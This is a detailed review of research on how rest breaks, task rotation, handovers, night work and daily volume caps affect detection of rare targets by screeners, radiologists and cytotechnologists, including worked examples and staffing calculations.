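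How long the gain from a break lasts makes a large difference to a schedule. Suppose the vial inspector's hit rate falls in a straight line from 80% to 65% over 30 minutes and then stays there. Over an hour without a break, the inspector finds 68.75% of the cracked vials. If a break after 30 minutes restores detection completely and the same decline begins again, the average for the hour rises to 72.5%. If the hit rate instead falls back to 65% in a straight line over the six minutes after the break, the average is only 69.5%. The restored share just after the break is 1 in both cases, but the break prevents five times as many misses when the decline is slower.

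The Army trainees seem to have got a lasting benefit from their break. They left the booth, whereas participants in the two later experiments mostly sat and stared at a cross, which is much like watching a screen. Lim and Kwok suggest that this partly explains the difference. The measures also differ, because the later experiments are most informative about speed, and Wang and colleagues' test contained no harmless items. For someone whose job is to catch rare errors, the Army result is more relevant, despite its age.

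### Short and often, or long and seldom

If gains fade quickly, frequent short pauses should work better than an occasional long one. *The vigilance decrement*, a history, describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins that supports this. Participants watched a clock like Mackworth's while also responding to flashes of light. When they paused for 30 seconds every five minutes, their detection declined much less and their responses slowed much less. The pauses took up about 9% of the time, half as much as the Army's breaks.

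Other results favour longer breaks. In the same year McCormack found that after 40 minutes of watching, a longer interruption improved response times more than a shorter one. Ross, Russell and Helton (2014) found that one minute of rest could reverse the decline, but only when it came early in the task.

These findings are compatible if a short pause is enough while performance has dropped only a little, but a longer one is needed once it has declined further. Boucsein and Thum (1997) found a similar pattern for fatigue over a working day. Short breaks were sufficient early in the shift, and longer ones were more effective towards the end. This pattern is plausible, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. A proper test would give everyone the same total rest and vary only how it was divided.

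Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, note that a break can also do harm instead of good when it is so long that people have to get back into the task. They classify breaks as micro-breaks of under three minutes, short breaks of three to ten minutes and long breaks of 30 to 60 minutes, which are mostly for meals. Most experiments have tested short breaks. Researchers can rarely vary long ones because laws and lunch schedules already fix them.

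### Breaks in more realistic work

Watching clocks or listening for tones in a laboratory is very unlike most jobs. In *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, Rees, Wiggins and colleagues used a somewhat more realistic task, in which 87 students controlled simulated trains for two 20-minute periods. The students who had any of five kinds of break between the periods did better afterwards than those who carried on.

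In *Work design for airport security officers*, Chavaillaz and Sauer (2019) had 72 students search X-ray images for guns and knives during an hour of simulated baggage screening. One group took two ten-minute breaks, another took two five-minute breaks, and the third took breaks whenever they liked. Performance did not differ between the groups, and the researchers suggested there may be workable alternatives to the European rule of a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening.

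That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. No group worked without breaks, so we can't calculate what share of any lost performance the breaks restored. All three schedules may have worked equally well, or none may have had any effect. The second is plausible because Buser and colleagues found that professional screeners' detection did not fall during an hour of screening simulated bags, even without breaks.

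The experiment could also have missed a useful difference. With 24 students on each schedule, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two schedules only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. If the students' hit rates had a standard deviation of eight points, which is only a guess, that would be more than six points, as large as the whole drop that airport screeners showed late in a busy session. A supervisor can conclude that halving the length of breaks is unlikely to be disastrous, but not that it is harmless.

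### Forty breast scans in two hours

Breast tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that separates overlapping layers of tissue, so each case takes longer to read. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) asked 45 experienced readers in the British health service to examine the same 40 cases, 19 of which were cancers. The reading took about 106 minutes. Twenty-one readers had breaks and 24 did not. The median break time was 7.6 minutes, but the article does not make clear whether this was per break or in total. Overall accuracy was 87% in both groups.

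| Measure | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, with breaks (median) | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Cancers found, without breaks (median) | 100% | 90% |
| Healthy cases cleared, with breaks | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Healthy cases cleared, without breaks | 83.4% | 86.9% |
| Overall accuracy, with breaks | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| Overall accuracy, without breaks | 86.6% | 87.8% |

The second half of the session is the fairer test, because nobody had rested before the first scheduled break at 40 minutes. The difference in accuracy in that half has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, because individual readers varied so much. The researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about seven points. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

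Accuracy is also a poor measure here. It combines cancers with healthy cases, so it hardly changes if tired readers recall fewer women, missing a few more cancers but clearing more healthy cases. The readers without breaks shifted in that direction, with median detection falling from 100% to 90% while they cleared more of the healthy cases. Neither change was statistically significant, and with about ten cancers in each half, the drop in detection amounts to one missed cancer.

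Detection did not fall among readers who had breaks, which would be a restored share of 1, but this is weak evidence that breaks help. Most of the contrast with readers who had no breaks comes from the first half, when they happened to do better, before breaks could have made any difference. In the second half, the two groups were only 2.3 points apart.

The researchers also did not assign breaks at random. Readers at the first three hospitals took breaks and readers at the other three did not, except for one who needed to stop. The researchers counted that reader in the group with breaks. A randomised trial with more cancers per reader would be much more informative, and it should report missed cancers and false alarms separately.

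### Feeling rested and detecting more

Partridge and colleagues had better evidence that breaks reduced fatigue. Readers with breaks scored 33 for fatigue on a scale from 0 to 100, and those without scored 44. Cameras on the monitor also recorded the readers' eyes. As the session went on, readers without breaks blinked for longer and reopened their eyes more slowly, which are usual signs of fatigue. The blinks of readers with breaks stayed much the same.

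Both results are less clear than they seem. The article describes the fatigue figures of 33 and 44 in some places as the level after the session and in others as the increase during it. If they are increases, both groups ended up almost equally tired, at about 65 and 68, because the readers with breaks started out more tired. The difference in blinking appeared during the second ten cases. If the readers worked at an even pace, they read about half of those cases before the first break, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the hospitals' readers rather than an effect of rest.

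Still, other studies suggest that breaks can make people feel better without helping them detect more, as happened with the professional screeners in the hour-long simulation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, cycling sped up responses at least as much as sitting still did. But participants finished the session more distressed than they began it if they had cycled or had no break, and not if they had sat still.

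A short break from a task can help people maintain their performance even if their minds wander just as much. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki gave 45 students a longer version of Schwartzman and colleagues' digit test, in which people press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some students watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a different demanding task, and the rest carried on. The researchers interrupted the test 34 times to ask whether the students were thinking about it.

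Accuracy fell significantly only among the students who had no break. Mind wandering increased in all three groups, and neither the film nor the other task slowed the increase. The breaks helped accuracy only when students said they were concentrating.

To find out what the film had preserved, Chen and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves towards one of two boundaries, here "press" and "hold back". The person acts when the total reaches a boundary. The drift rate is how quickly evidence accumulates, and the distance between the boundaries is how much evidence the person requires. For the digit 3, the drift rate towards holding back fell by 0.60 without a break but by only 0.07 after the film, so the restored share was (0.60 − 0.07) ÷ 0.60, or 0.88. The groups were so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere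 from about 0.2 to more than 1, and the difference in accuracy between those two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

If the result holds up, rest helps people judge well while they are paying attention but does not stop their attention from lapsing. This would limit how much breaks can help, since recent studies suggest that lapses cause much of the vigilance decrement. A person could come back from a break, judge most items better than before and still miss an obvious target because their attention lapsed.

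### Fixed or self-chosen breaks

Workers who set their own pace can rest when they need to, but those on an assembly line or facing a queue of passengers usually need scheduled breaks. IOGP's *Fatigue Sheet Breaks* (2019), guidance from the oil and gas producers' association, warns that a fixed break may come after performance has declined, or so early that it interrupts the work for no benefit. It cites a study in which drivers managed their fatigue best when they chose when to stop.

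To time their own breaks well, people must notice when their performance declines, but fatigue is easier to notice than a missed target. Screeners in the 18-week airport trial seemed not to notice when their performance was slipping. In Chavaillaz and Sauer's simulation, self-chosen breaks worked no better than fixed ones, though that comparison may be weak evidence.

Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021), in *'I need a break'*, separated the effect of choosing a break's length from the effect of resting. Some participants decided how long their break would last. Each was matched with a participant who got a break of the same length without choosing it, and a third group had no break. Detection declined in all three groups. Those who chose made fewer false alarms than their matched counterparts, but they also adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Choice seems to have made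 them more cautious without making them better at detecting targets, which would be a disadvantage where a missed target is much worse than a false alarm.

It therefore still seems best to set a latest time for the break and let watchers take it sooner. The Army experiments support a break within 30 minutes when signals are brief and the watcher can't control their pace. Breaks can be less frequent when items remain available until the watcher decides, because detection declines less and there is less for a break to restore.

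### Knowing when the break ends

A person on a break who might have to start again at any moment is still on watch. Schumann and colleagues exclude this kind of waiting from their definition of rest, because people can't let go of the task while they are listening for it to resume. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, think such waiting may explain why some experiments found no benefit from breaks. Their own experiments did find a benefit, and people in them received a message every 20 seconds with the time left in the break. Helton and Russell did not test a break without these messages, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

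A supervisor can easily announce the length of the break and send alarms and messages to someone else until it is over. Time that a screener spends beside the machine in case a colleague needs help does not count as a break.

Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees how long they would be in the booth and let them keep their watches, while 20 others handed in their watches and were not told. The trainees who knew the time improved by 18% towards the end of the 135 minutes, but only because they had fallen well below the others in the middle. Over the whole session they did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. People who know when a session will end may save their effort for the end, so a supervisor who measures detection only in the last few minutes before a break could miss the worst part of the session.

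## Rotating people to another task

Rotation means moving a person to a different duty instead of giving them rest. European screeners, for example, may search bags by hand during their ten minutes away from the X-ray images. Somebody has to search the bags anyway, so the employer loses almost no paid time, which is why rotation is attractive. Some proposals for overseeing AI agents also include it. Rotation should be able to replace rest if watching is merely monotonous, but if watching uses up a mental resource, the new duty must not use the same resource.

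### An interruption of 106 seconds

Helton and Russell compared the two remedies directly in a pair of experiments with students in New Zealand. A small black oval flashed on the screen for a fifth of a second, 50 times a minute, to the left or right of a central cross. Students pressed the space bar if the oval was 25 millimetres from the cross and did nothing if it was 20. A real loss of sensitivity is most plausible in this kind of task, because the ovals came fast and the students had to remember the two distances.

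The researchers measured sensitivity with A′ ("A-prime"), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. With h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, the usual formula is:

A′ = 0.5 + (h − f)(1 + h − f) ÷ [4h(1 − f)]

When the vial inspector's hit rate drops from 80% to 65% while false alarms stay at 5%, A′ falls by 0.043, from 0.932 to 0.889.

In the first experiment, 266 students watched the ovals for 1.76 minutes. For the next 1.76 minutes, some rested in front of a countdown, some switched to a different watch, pressing the bar for a rare "O" among Ds and reversed Ds, and the rest carried on with the ovals. All then watched ovals for another 53 seconds. A′, the measure of sensitivity, rose by 0.016 after rest but fell by 0.024 after the letter watch and by 0.025 among students who had carried on. Switching watches therefore did not help sensitivity, but it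 did reduce the slowing of responses. They slowed by 33 milliseconds after the letter watch, compared with 70 without an interruption and 18 after rest.

The second experiment tested 521 students, used periods of 1.76 minutes throughout and added two kinds of interruption. In the verbal memory task, students saw four capital letters and then one small letter, and pressed the bar if it matched one of the four. In the spatial memory task, they saw three dots and then a circle, and pressed the bar if the circle appeared where a dot had been.

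| Interruption | A′ just before | A′ just after | Change | Restored share | Restored share, compared with carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | +0.053 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Verbal memory | 0.859 | 0.882 | +0.024 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Letter watch | 0.867 | 0.871 | +0.004 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Spatial memory | 0.863 | 0.853 | −0.011 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.874 | 0.831 | −0.043 | −1.7 | 0 |

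Both restored shares use 0.900, the average score of all five groups in the opening period, as the fresh level. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.001 from the difference between the scores beside them. Only the changes after rest and with no interruption were statistically significant, although the gain after the verbal memory task was close (p = 0.063). Rested students finished above the fresh level, perhaps because they had had more practice by then.

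The last column calculates the restored share as for the Army experiments, by comparing people who stopped with people who did not. Rotation looks much better on this measure. Students who did the letter watch came back no sharper than they had left, but the uninterrupted students got a good deal worse in the same two minutes. Someone scheduling watchers usually wants to know how a returning watcher compares with one who never left, so this column is the more useful of the two.

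Judging by the published confidence intervals, the verbal memory and letter groups did better than the uninterrupted group by more than chance would explain. Rest's advantage over verbal memory is less certain, at 0.029 with a margin of error of about ±0.031. The letter watch had no benefit in one experiment but recovered more than half of the loss in the other.

None of the interruptions improved response speed much. Average response times rose from 505 to 554 milliseconds over the first two periods, and even rest shortened them by only 12 milliseconds, about a fifth of the increase.

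### How far these results reach

Targets appeared in 18% of Helton and Russell's trials, whereas a baggage screener may never see a real bomb. The second experiment lasted about seven minutes, which is shorter than many screeners' breaks. The volunteers were students with an average age of about 20, and each oval disappeared before they could look at it again. These differences don't make the ranking wrong, but the size of the restored shares is probably a poor guide to the fifth hour of a shift.

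A further difficulty is that A′ varies somewhat with a person's readiness to say yes, which it is meant to exclude. If the vial inspector's criterion rises while d′ stays the same, so that hits fall to 65% and false alarms to 1.7%, A′ drops from 0.932 to 0.904. That drop is larger than the whole gain after verbal memory. Helton and Russell do not give hit and false alarm rates for each group, so part of their ranking could reflect how willing students were to press the bar.

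### Overlap or workload

Helton and Russell explain the ranking by how much each activity draws on the same mental resources as watching ovals, which they say are spatial memory and the capacity to keep watching for a signal. The verbal task needs neither, the spatial task needs the first, the letter watch needs the second, and continuing without interruption needs both. Rest should therefore come first and the verbal task next, then the spatial task and the letter watch in either order, with no interruption last. Only two of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, a probability of 0.017 at random, and the results for both sensitivity and speed matched one of them.

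This overstates the support for overlap in particular. Almost every theory of the decrement predicts that no interruption will rank last, and anyone who believes in rest will rank it first. That leaves six possible orders for the three tasks in the middle, and two of them fit, so the tasks would fit by chance one time in three. The researchers acknowledge that the three tasks may also have differed in how much mental work they required.

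The same researchers later tried to separate the effect of the kind of work from the effect of the amount. They compared six conditions: rest, carrying on, and four memory tasks, either verbal or spatial, in which people compared each item with the previous one or the one three back. Rest was again best and carrying on worst, and the full ranking matched one of the two the researchers had predicted, out of 720 possible rankings. If rest is assumed to come first and carrying on last, only 24 rankings remain, so the probability of a match by chance is 1 in 12. This is better support for overlap, but still modest for a theory that supervisors are meant to use when deciding which duties to pair.

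The monotony theory has a harder time accounting for the benefit of plain rest. Watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than doing a memory task with new letters every few seconds, yet students' performance recovered more after the countdown. Helton and Russell acknowledge that resting students may have relieved the monotony by daydreaming, but point out that this would not explain how the other tasks ranked.

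### A demanding task in place of rest

Ralph and colleagues came closer to the opposite conclusion in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (2017). A demanding task in the middle of a watch relieved the slowing of responses as much as rest did. If watching drained a general supply of mental energy, more hard work should have made the slowing worse. But detection accuracy did not differ between the groups, so the finding concerns speed and leaves open whether rotation reduces missed targets.

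In Chen and colleagues' version of the digit test, one group spent the three-minute interruption on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the colour it spells. This group's accuracy held up better than that of students who continued without interruption (p = 0.042). On the surface, this demanding task worked as well as the landscape film.

The drift-diffusion model suggests that switching to the Stroop task worked differently from watching the film. The rate at which students gathered evidence for holding back from the digit 3 fell by 0.60 with no break and by 0.43 after the Stroop task, so the task restored 28% of the loss, compared with 88% for the film. Students who switched tasks also began to require more evidence before they acted. They seem to have judged less well and made up for it by being more careful.

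If that is right, rotation should work where people have time to be careful, and it may fail where they have to hurry through a queue. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since the groups had only 13 to 17 students. Caution clearly increased within the Stroop group, but the difference between that group and the students who carried on could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The more cautious students also did not become measurably slower, though one would expect them to.

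### Two digits in fifty minutes

In 2011, Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras made the boldest claim for switching tasks. They thought that attention to a goal fades much as people stop feeling the clothes on their skin. On this view, a watcher still has plenty of capacity but is no longer attending to the aim of the task. Setting that aim aside for a moment should refresh it, so the length of the break would hardly matter.

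The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people did a repetitive 50-minute computer task. One group did only the task. Two groups memorised four digits beforehand and had to respond if one appeared during the task, but digits appeared for only one of these groups, and only twice. The fourth group saw the same digits but had instructions to ignore them. Performance declined clearly in every group except the one that responded to digits, which showed no decline.

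The well-chosen comparison groups show that neither memorising digits nor seeing them was enough to prevent the decline. But the people who responded to digits were also the only ones who found that something besides the usual targets could appear and need a response. That would be a good reason to keep looking at the screen, whether or not their original goal had faded. Planted test items might have the same effect at an airport.

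Helton and Russell disputed the finding in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused* (2012), and the size of the effect alone is reason for doubt. Two moments of distraction in 50 minutes supposedly eliminated the decline, whereas nearly two minutes of verbal memory work only partly reversed it in a later experiment by Helton and Russell. Ariga and Lleras also had only about 21 people in each of their four groups.

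Other researchers still cite the result. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2022) lists it among the evidence that very short breaks help, and reports that its own participants recovered after one-minute breaks between blocks. Those participants stopped work during the breaks, so their recovery supports short rests but doesn't test switching tasks. An employer could add an occasional small diversion to a watch at little expense, but it would be unwise to lengthen the session because of it.

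### Choosing the other duty

These experiments suggest that switching to a different duty is usually better than continuing the watch but rarely better than resting, and that it helps more the less the new duty resembles the watch. A screener who moves from cabin bags to hold baggage is still searching X-ray images for the same rare objects. Moving to a bank of security cameras changes the pictures but not the long wait for something to happen, which is roughly what the letter watch did to the students. A hand search is a better choice, because the screener stands up, works with one bag at a time and usually finds out at once whether something is there. Talking to passengers is the least like reading images.

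The same reasoning applies to people who approve an AI agent's commands. Auditing yesterday's approvals would be a poor task to rotate them to, because it means reading the same sort of text for the same sort of error. Calling customers would be better.

How demanding the new task should be may depend on how demanding the last one was. Some accounts that Hemmerich and colleagues review distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do, from active fatigue, which comes from having too much. In one study, performance declined under both light and heavy mental loads but not under a moderate one, although later work has not always reproduced this. A screener who has had only three bags in ten minutes might therefore benefit from a more demanding task, while one who has just cleared a holiday queue needs an easier one or a rest.

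Many watchers already rotate a little without a formal plan. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1985 review by Craig in which inspectors often inspected for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, even when the whole inspection lasted hours. American screeners also stop to flag bags, consult colleagues or wait for passengers to clear the end of the belt. A supervisor should measure these unplanned pauses before adding formal rotation, which may add little in a job that already has many of them. Moving image review to a quiet room removes most of these pauses, so rotation may matter more there.

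### What a handover costs

Each rotation hands the task to a new person, which is risky in some jobs. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, commissioned research on handovers between controllers because that is when they are most likely to forget or miscommunicate something, which can lead to incidents. In 1999, analysts at Britain's air traffic service found that a disproportionate number of reported incidents seemed to occur within ten minutes of a handover.

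If the first ten minutes after a handover are riskier, shortening sessions to protect attention could add more risk at handovers than it removes later in the session. Those ten minutes make up half of all watching when sessions last 20 minutes, compared with a quarter when they last 40.

How much a switch of task disrupts the work depends on what the watcher has to remember. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, people keeping track of moving dots identified an average of 2.53 targets after a 30-second interruption, barely more than the 2.08 expected from guessing. The dots had moved in the meantime, and nothing on the screen showed which ones were targets. By contrast, *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* reports a delay of 229 milliseconds when people resumed a simple sequence of steps, which is too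 short to matter when planning a rota.

Switching tasks lowers accuracy more when people are tired. In *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory*, accuracy fell from 94% to 88% when rested people broke off to do another task, and from 92% to 84% when they were tired. A pause without another task lowered accuracy by four points when they were rested and six when they were tired. These people were returning to their own work, whereas someone who takes over from a colleague has to be told the information.

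An X-ray image of a bag contains nearly everything the next screener needs, so screeners can swap between bags with almost no disruption. An air traffic controller has to brief a replacement on the whole sector. An approver who takes over halfway through an agent's task needs less background than a controller but more than a screener, because a harmless-looking command may be dangerous given what the agent did ten minutes earlier. When decisions depend on earlier events in this way, it is better to change people at the end of a task than at a fixed time. Schumann and colleagues also note, in their discussion of interruptions, that people tend to keep an unfinished job in mind and want to go back to it. Someone called away in the middle of a decision may therefore still be thinking about it during their next duty.

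### How many trained people one seat needs

If each person spends a fixed time at the seat and a fixed time away from it, the number of people needed is:

people per seat = (minutes at the seat + minutes away) ÷ minutes at the seat

| Pattern | People per seat | Share of paid time spent resting | Turns at the seat in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes watching, 40 on other duties | 3 | 0% | 24 |
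| 30 watching, 60 on other duties | 3 | 0% | 16 |
| 30 watching, 10 resting | 1.33 | 25% | 16 |
| 20 watching, 30 on other duties, 10 resting | 3 | 17% | 24 |

The 30 and 60 pattern is close to what Speed and colleagues describe at American checkpoints, where officers train for six duties and spend about an hour away from the X-ray between sessions. The 30 and 10 pattern needs four people for every three seats, with one person resting at any moment.

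Rotation adds no staffing cost only if there is enough other work. Three people who each watch for 20 minutes an hour can staff one X-ray seat and two other posts with nobody idle. If the checkpoint has only one other post to fill, one of the three is always idle, and the employer pays for unplanned rest.

Training is the larger expense. Filling fifteen seats takes 45 qualified screeners if each watches for 20 minutes and spends 40 away, but 20 if each watches for 30 minutes and spends 10 away. Each of the 45 gets less practice and takes longer to assess. At the airport in the 18-week trial, it took about 36 ordinary sessions to show a screener a hundred planted threats. A screener working six hours a day would reach that number in three days by alternating 20 minutes of images with 10 minutes away, but would need six days if they watched for 20 minutes in each hour.

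Handovers slightly increase the number of staff needed. If each new watcher sits beside the old one for two minutes before taking over, the 30 and 10 pattern takes 42 minutes of staff time for every 30 minutes at the seat, so 15 seats need 21 people instead of 20.

On present evidence, the last pattern in the table is a sensible compromise where a suitable second duty exists. It puts the person on that duty for half of each hour and still includes ten minutes of rest, in case the second duty is less restorative than it appears. Where there is no suitable second duty, or where qualified people are scarce, it is simpler to provide paid rest breaks.

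### Testing rotation at work

No field study seems to have separated the effects of rotation from those of rest. European screeners can do other work or rest during their time away from the images, and American screeners' hour away mixes several duties with whatever rest they get. To help decide whether officers should specialise, Speed and colleagues planned to have about 240 officers from six airports search simulated bags for two hours without a break. That design can show how long people last at the X-ray, but not how an hour of other duties would affect them, because nobody changes duty.

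An airport that uses planted threats could find out fairly easily whether screeners detect more after resting or after searching bags by hand. It would assign one or the other at random for each ten-minute spell away from the images, then compare hit rates in the next session. Each screener would experience both conditions many times, so differences in skill between screeners would largely cancel out. The airport would need about 2,000 planted threats in each condition, or about 740 sessions of 20 minutes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 85% and 88%. The 18-week trial collected 2,376 sessions at a single airport. The comparison would work best at busy times, because detection hardly fell when the load was low, which left little for rest or rotation to restore.

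## Limits on daily hours, total volume and night work

Rest breaks and task rotation address the decline in detection that builds up within a session. Long hours, lost sleep and the time of day can also lower detection, and a short break may do little to offset their effects. Anyone who sets a daily limit therefore needs to know how much of a watcher's decline comes from time in the session and how much from the shift as a whole.

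Comparing hit rates at the start of each session separates the decline within sessions from the decline over the day. Suppose the vial inspector's hit rate starts the day at 80% and falls to 65% by the end of the first session. The sixth session starts at 74%, straight after a break, and ends at 59%. The hit rate falls 15 percentage points within each session, and the starting rate has fallen six points over the day. If the next break brings the inspector back to 74%, it restores all of the loss measured from the start of the sixth session, but only 0.71 (15 ÷ 21) of the loss measured from the start of the day. More breaks of the same kind would not recover the other six points, but a shorter day or more sleep might.

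### Four hours without a break

*Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed a test in which 66 working airport screeners searched simulated X-ray images for guns, knives, bombs and opaque objects. The screeners worked without breaks for four hours or 1,000 images, whichever came first. For security reasons the researchers scaled the hit and false alarm rates by an undisclosed constant, so the results show the direction of each change but not its size.

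The false alarm rate fell from the first hour to the second. The hit rate's decline was clear only in the third and fourth hours. Screeners also answered faster after the first hour. Sensitivity, measured by A′, did not change.

The response times suggest that screeners probably gave up searching sooner in later hours. This lowers hits and false alarms together, as a stricter criterion would, even if a person needs as much evidence as before. The researchers divided each response time into time spent searching the image and time spent on everything else, such as deciding whether an object was a threat. In later hours, screeners who found a threat had searched for less time but took just as long over the rest. Practice is a less likely explanation, because it would probably have helped them recognise threats more quickly as well. The test may have encouraged shorter searches, because anyone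 who averaged less than 14.4 seconds per image could finish before the four hours were up.

Since nobody took a break, the study can't show whether the loss in the third hour came from the long unbroken session or from the length of the working day. Ghylin and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results. Inspectors who checked aircraft parts for four hours, taking breaks when they chose, did as well in the second half as in the first. But an expert searching for noxious weeds from a helicopter detected far fewer in the afternoon than in the morning, and did even worse when flying all day. The light also changes between morning and afternoon, so tiredness may not explain the whole difference.

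### Thirty-five hours awake

*Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task* (Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2008) tested the effects of night work and sleep loss in the same people. For five days, 24 healthy volunteers with no screening experience judged batches of 200 simulated X-ray images, one batch every two hours. A quarter of the images contained a gun or a knife. At one point they stayed awake for 35 hours, working through a night and the following day.

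| Source of the loss | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (A′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within a session | Fell from 60.2% to 52.2% | Not given | No change |
| Work at night | No clear change | Rose | Fell |
| Work on the day after a sleepless night | Fell | No change reported | Fell |

The hit rates in the first row come from the University of Pennsylvania's *Occupational Safety & Sleep*, a summary of research there. Within a session, volunteers became more reluctant to report a threat but could still tell threats from harmless items as well as before. Without sleep, they became worse at telling the difference. Planted test items and prompt feedback can change how readily people report a threat, but they can't replace lost sleep. (Stimulants may help sleep-deprived people for a time.)

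The contrast in the table is less clear than it looks, because A′ varies somewhat with the criterion. Hits and false alarms also rose over the five days, presumably as the volunteers got used to the task, and some of the extra false alarms at night may be part of that trend. Still, other research has also found that lost sleep causes errors. A release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2007) describes 31 people who searched displays for a target every two hours during 36 hours awake. As time went on, they searched faster and made more errors.

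Short breaks seem to relieve sleepiness only briefly. In a NASA-funded study described by the University of Pennsylvania, two-man crews flew a Boeing 747 simulator through a six-hour night flight. Pilots who had a short break every hour were less sleepy for at least 15 minutes afterwards, and the breaks may have masked sleepiness for up to 25 minutes, which leaves more than half of each hour without any benefit. Ghylin and colleagues also cite a study of inspectors looking for cracks in metal parts, in which a three-minute break every 20 minutes improved performance during the day but not at night. Neither study measured rare-target detection after a full night's watch, but both suggest that breaks that work by day can't be relied on at night.

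A supervisor could instead test people's reactions before they start work. Basner and Rubinstein gave 36 volunteers a three-minute reaction test repeatedly during 34 hours awake. Those who did well on it detected threats in simulated bags at a rate 7% higher than those who did badly. An employer would still have to show that the test identifies professionals who are about to miss things.

### Night shifts at an airport

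A night shift is much less severe than 35 hours without sleep, and people who work several in a row can partly adapt. *Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* reports that the first night shift was the worst, with three times as many lapses on a reaction test as in the daytime.

In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in real work. They analysed the decisions that 1,437 screeners at a European airport made on about four million bags and 82,251 planted threats. Some shifts started between midnight and 3 a.m., others between 3 and 6 a.m. or between 6 and 8 a.m.

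Screeners found 95% of planted threats, and the hit rate did not differ reliably between standard morning, early and night shifts. False alarms averaged 14% of bags. Compared with standard morning shifts, they were 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts and 0.45 points higher on early shifts. The researchers do not give a margin of error for the hit rate, but if a tenth of the planted threats appeared on night shifts, it would be roughly half a percentage point either way, small enough to rule out a large drop in detection on night shifts.

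The screeners' results may differ from those in the laboratory partly because the screeners had time to spare. They averaged about eight seconds per image and could take up to 21. Their speed did follow the body clock, slowing in the first hours after waking and again after midday. As with the mammogram readers, a drowsy person can protect accuracy by looking longer if the item stays in view.

National rules also limited the screeners to three night or early shifts in a row, followed by 48 hours off, and a session at the screen typically lasted about 20 minutes. The airport considered people's preferences when scheduling shifts, so those who coped badly with nights may have avoided them. The study therefore supports night work with short sessions and few nights in a row, but it can't show what would happen without those limits. It also gives no reason to treat a 4 a.m. start as easier than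 a night shift. A rule that covers only shifts starting before 3 a.m. would leave out people who get up at 2 a.m. to start work at 4.

### One hundred slides a day

Cytotechnologists examine slides of cells under a microscope, mostly for early signs of cervical cancer. United States law limits how many they may examine, and it is the clearest example of a cap on items. The text of 42 CFR 493.1274 in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, current to 14 August 2026, allows one person at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The person must spread them over a working day of at least eight hours. For someone who examines slides for less than eight hours, the limit shrinks in proportion:

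maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who spends four hours at the microscope may therefore examine up to 50 slides. In effect, the rule limits pace as well as volume, to 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who works ten hours still has to stop at 100. The limit applies to the combined total from every laboratory where the person works.

Employers may not use the national maximum of 100 slides as a target. A supervisor must set a personal maximum for each cytotechnologist, based partly on a re-examination of 10% of the cases that person called negative, and must reassess it at least every six months. *How Many Slides* reports Thompson and Mason's survey of 244 cytologists, who examined an average of 55.4 slides a day, so the national maximum probably made little difference to most of them.

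The regulation gives no evidence for the figure of 100. It predates machines that help find suspicious cells, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the first such machine in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day, and five years later it allowed 170 for a second machine.

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) explain in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* how weak the evidence was for a limit of 200 slides a day. The trial behind it involved eight cytotechnologists. Its highest daily average, 230 slides, was scaled up to eight hours from someone who examined slides for only 4.5 hours a day, or about 129 slides. Its peak of 320 came from multiplying one person's fastest hourly rate by eight. Both calculations assume that people can keep up the same pace all day, but a daily limit exists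 because they may not.

### Whether fewer slides means fewer misses

Elsheikh and colleagues asked three cytotechnologists at an Indiana laboratory to work at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and then to try to go about another 15% faster for two weeks. A machine picked out 22 small areas on each slide. If those looked normal, the cytotechnologist could pass the slide; otherwise they had to examine all of it. Their colleagues then rechecked every slide.

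| Measure | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed slides, as a share of abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

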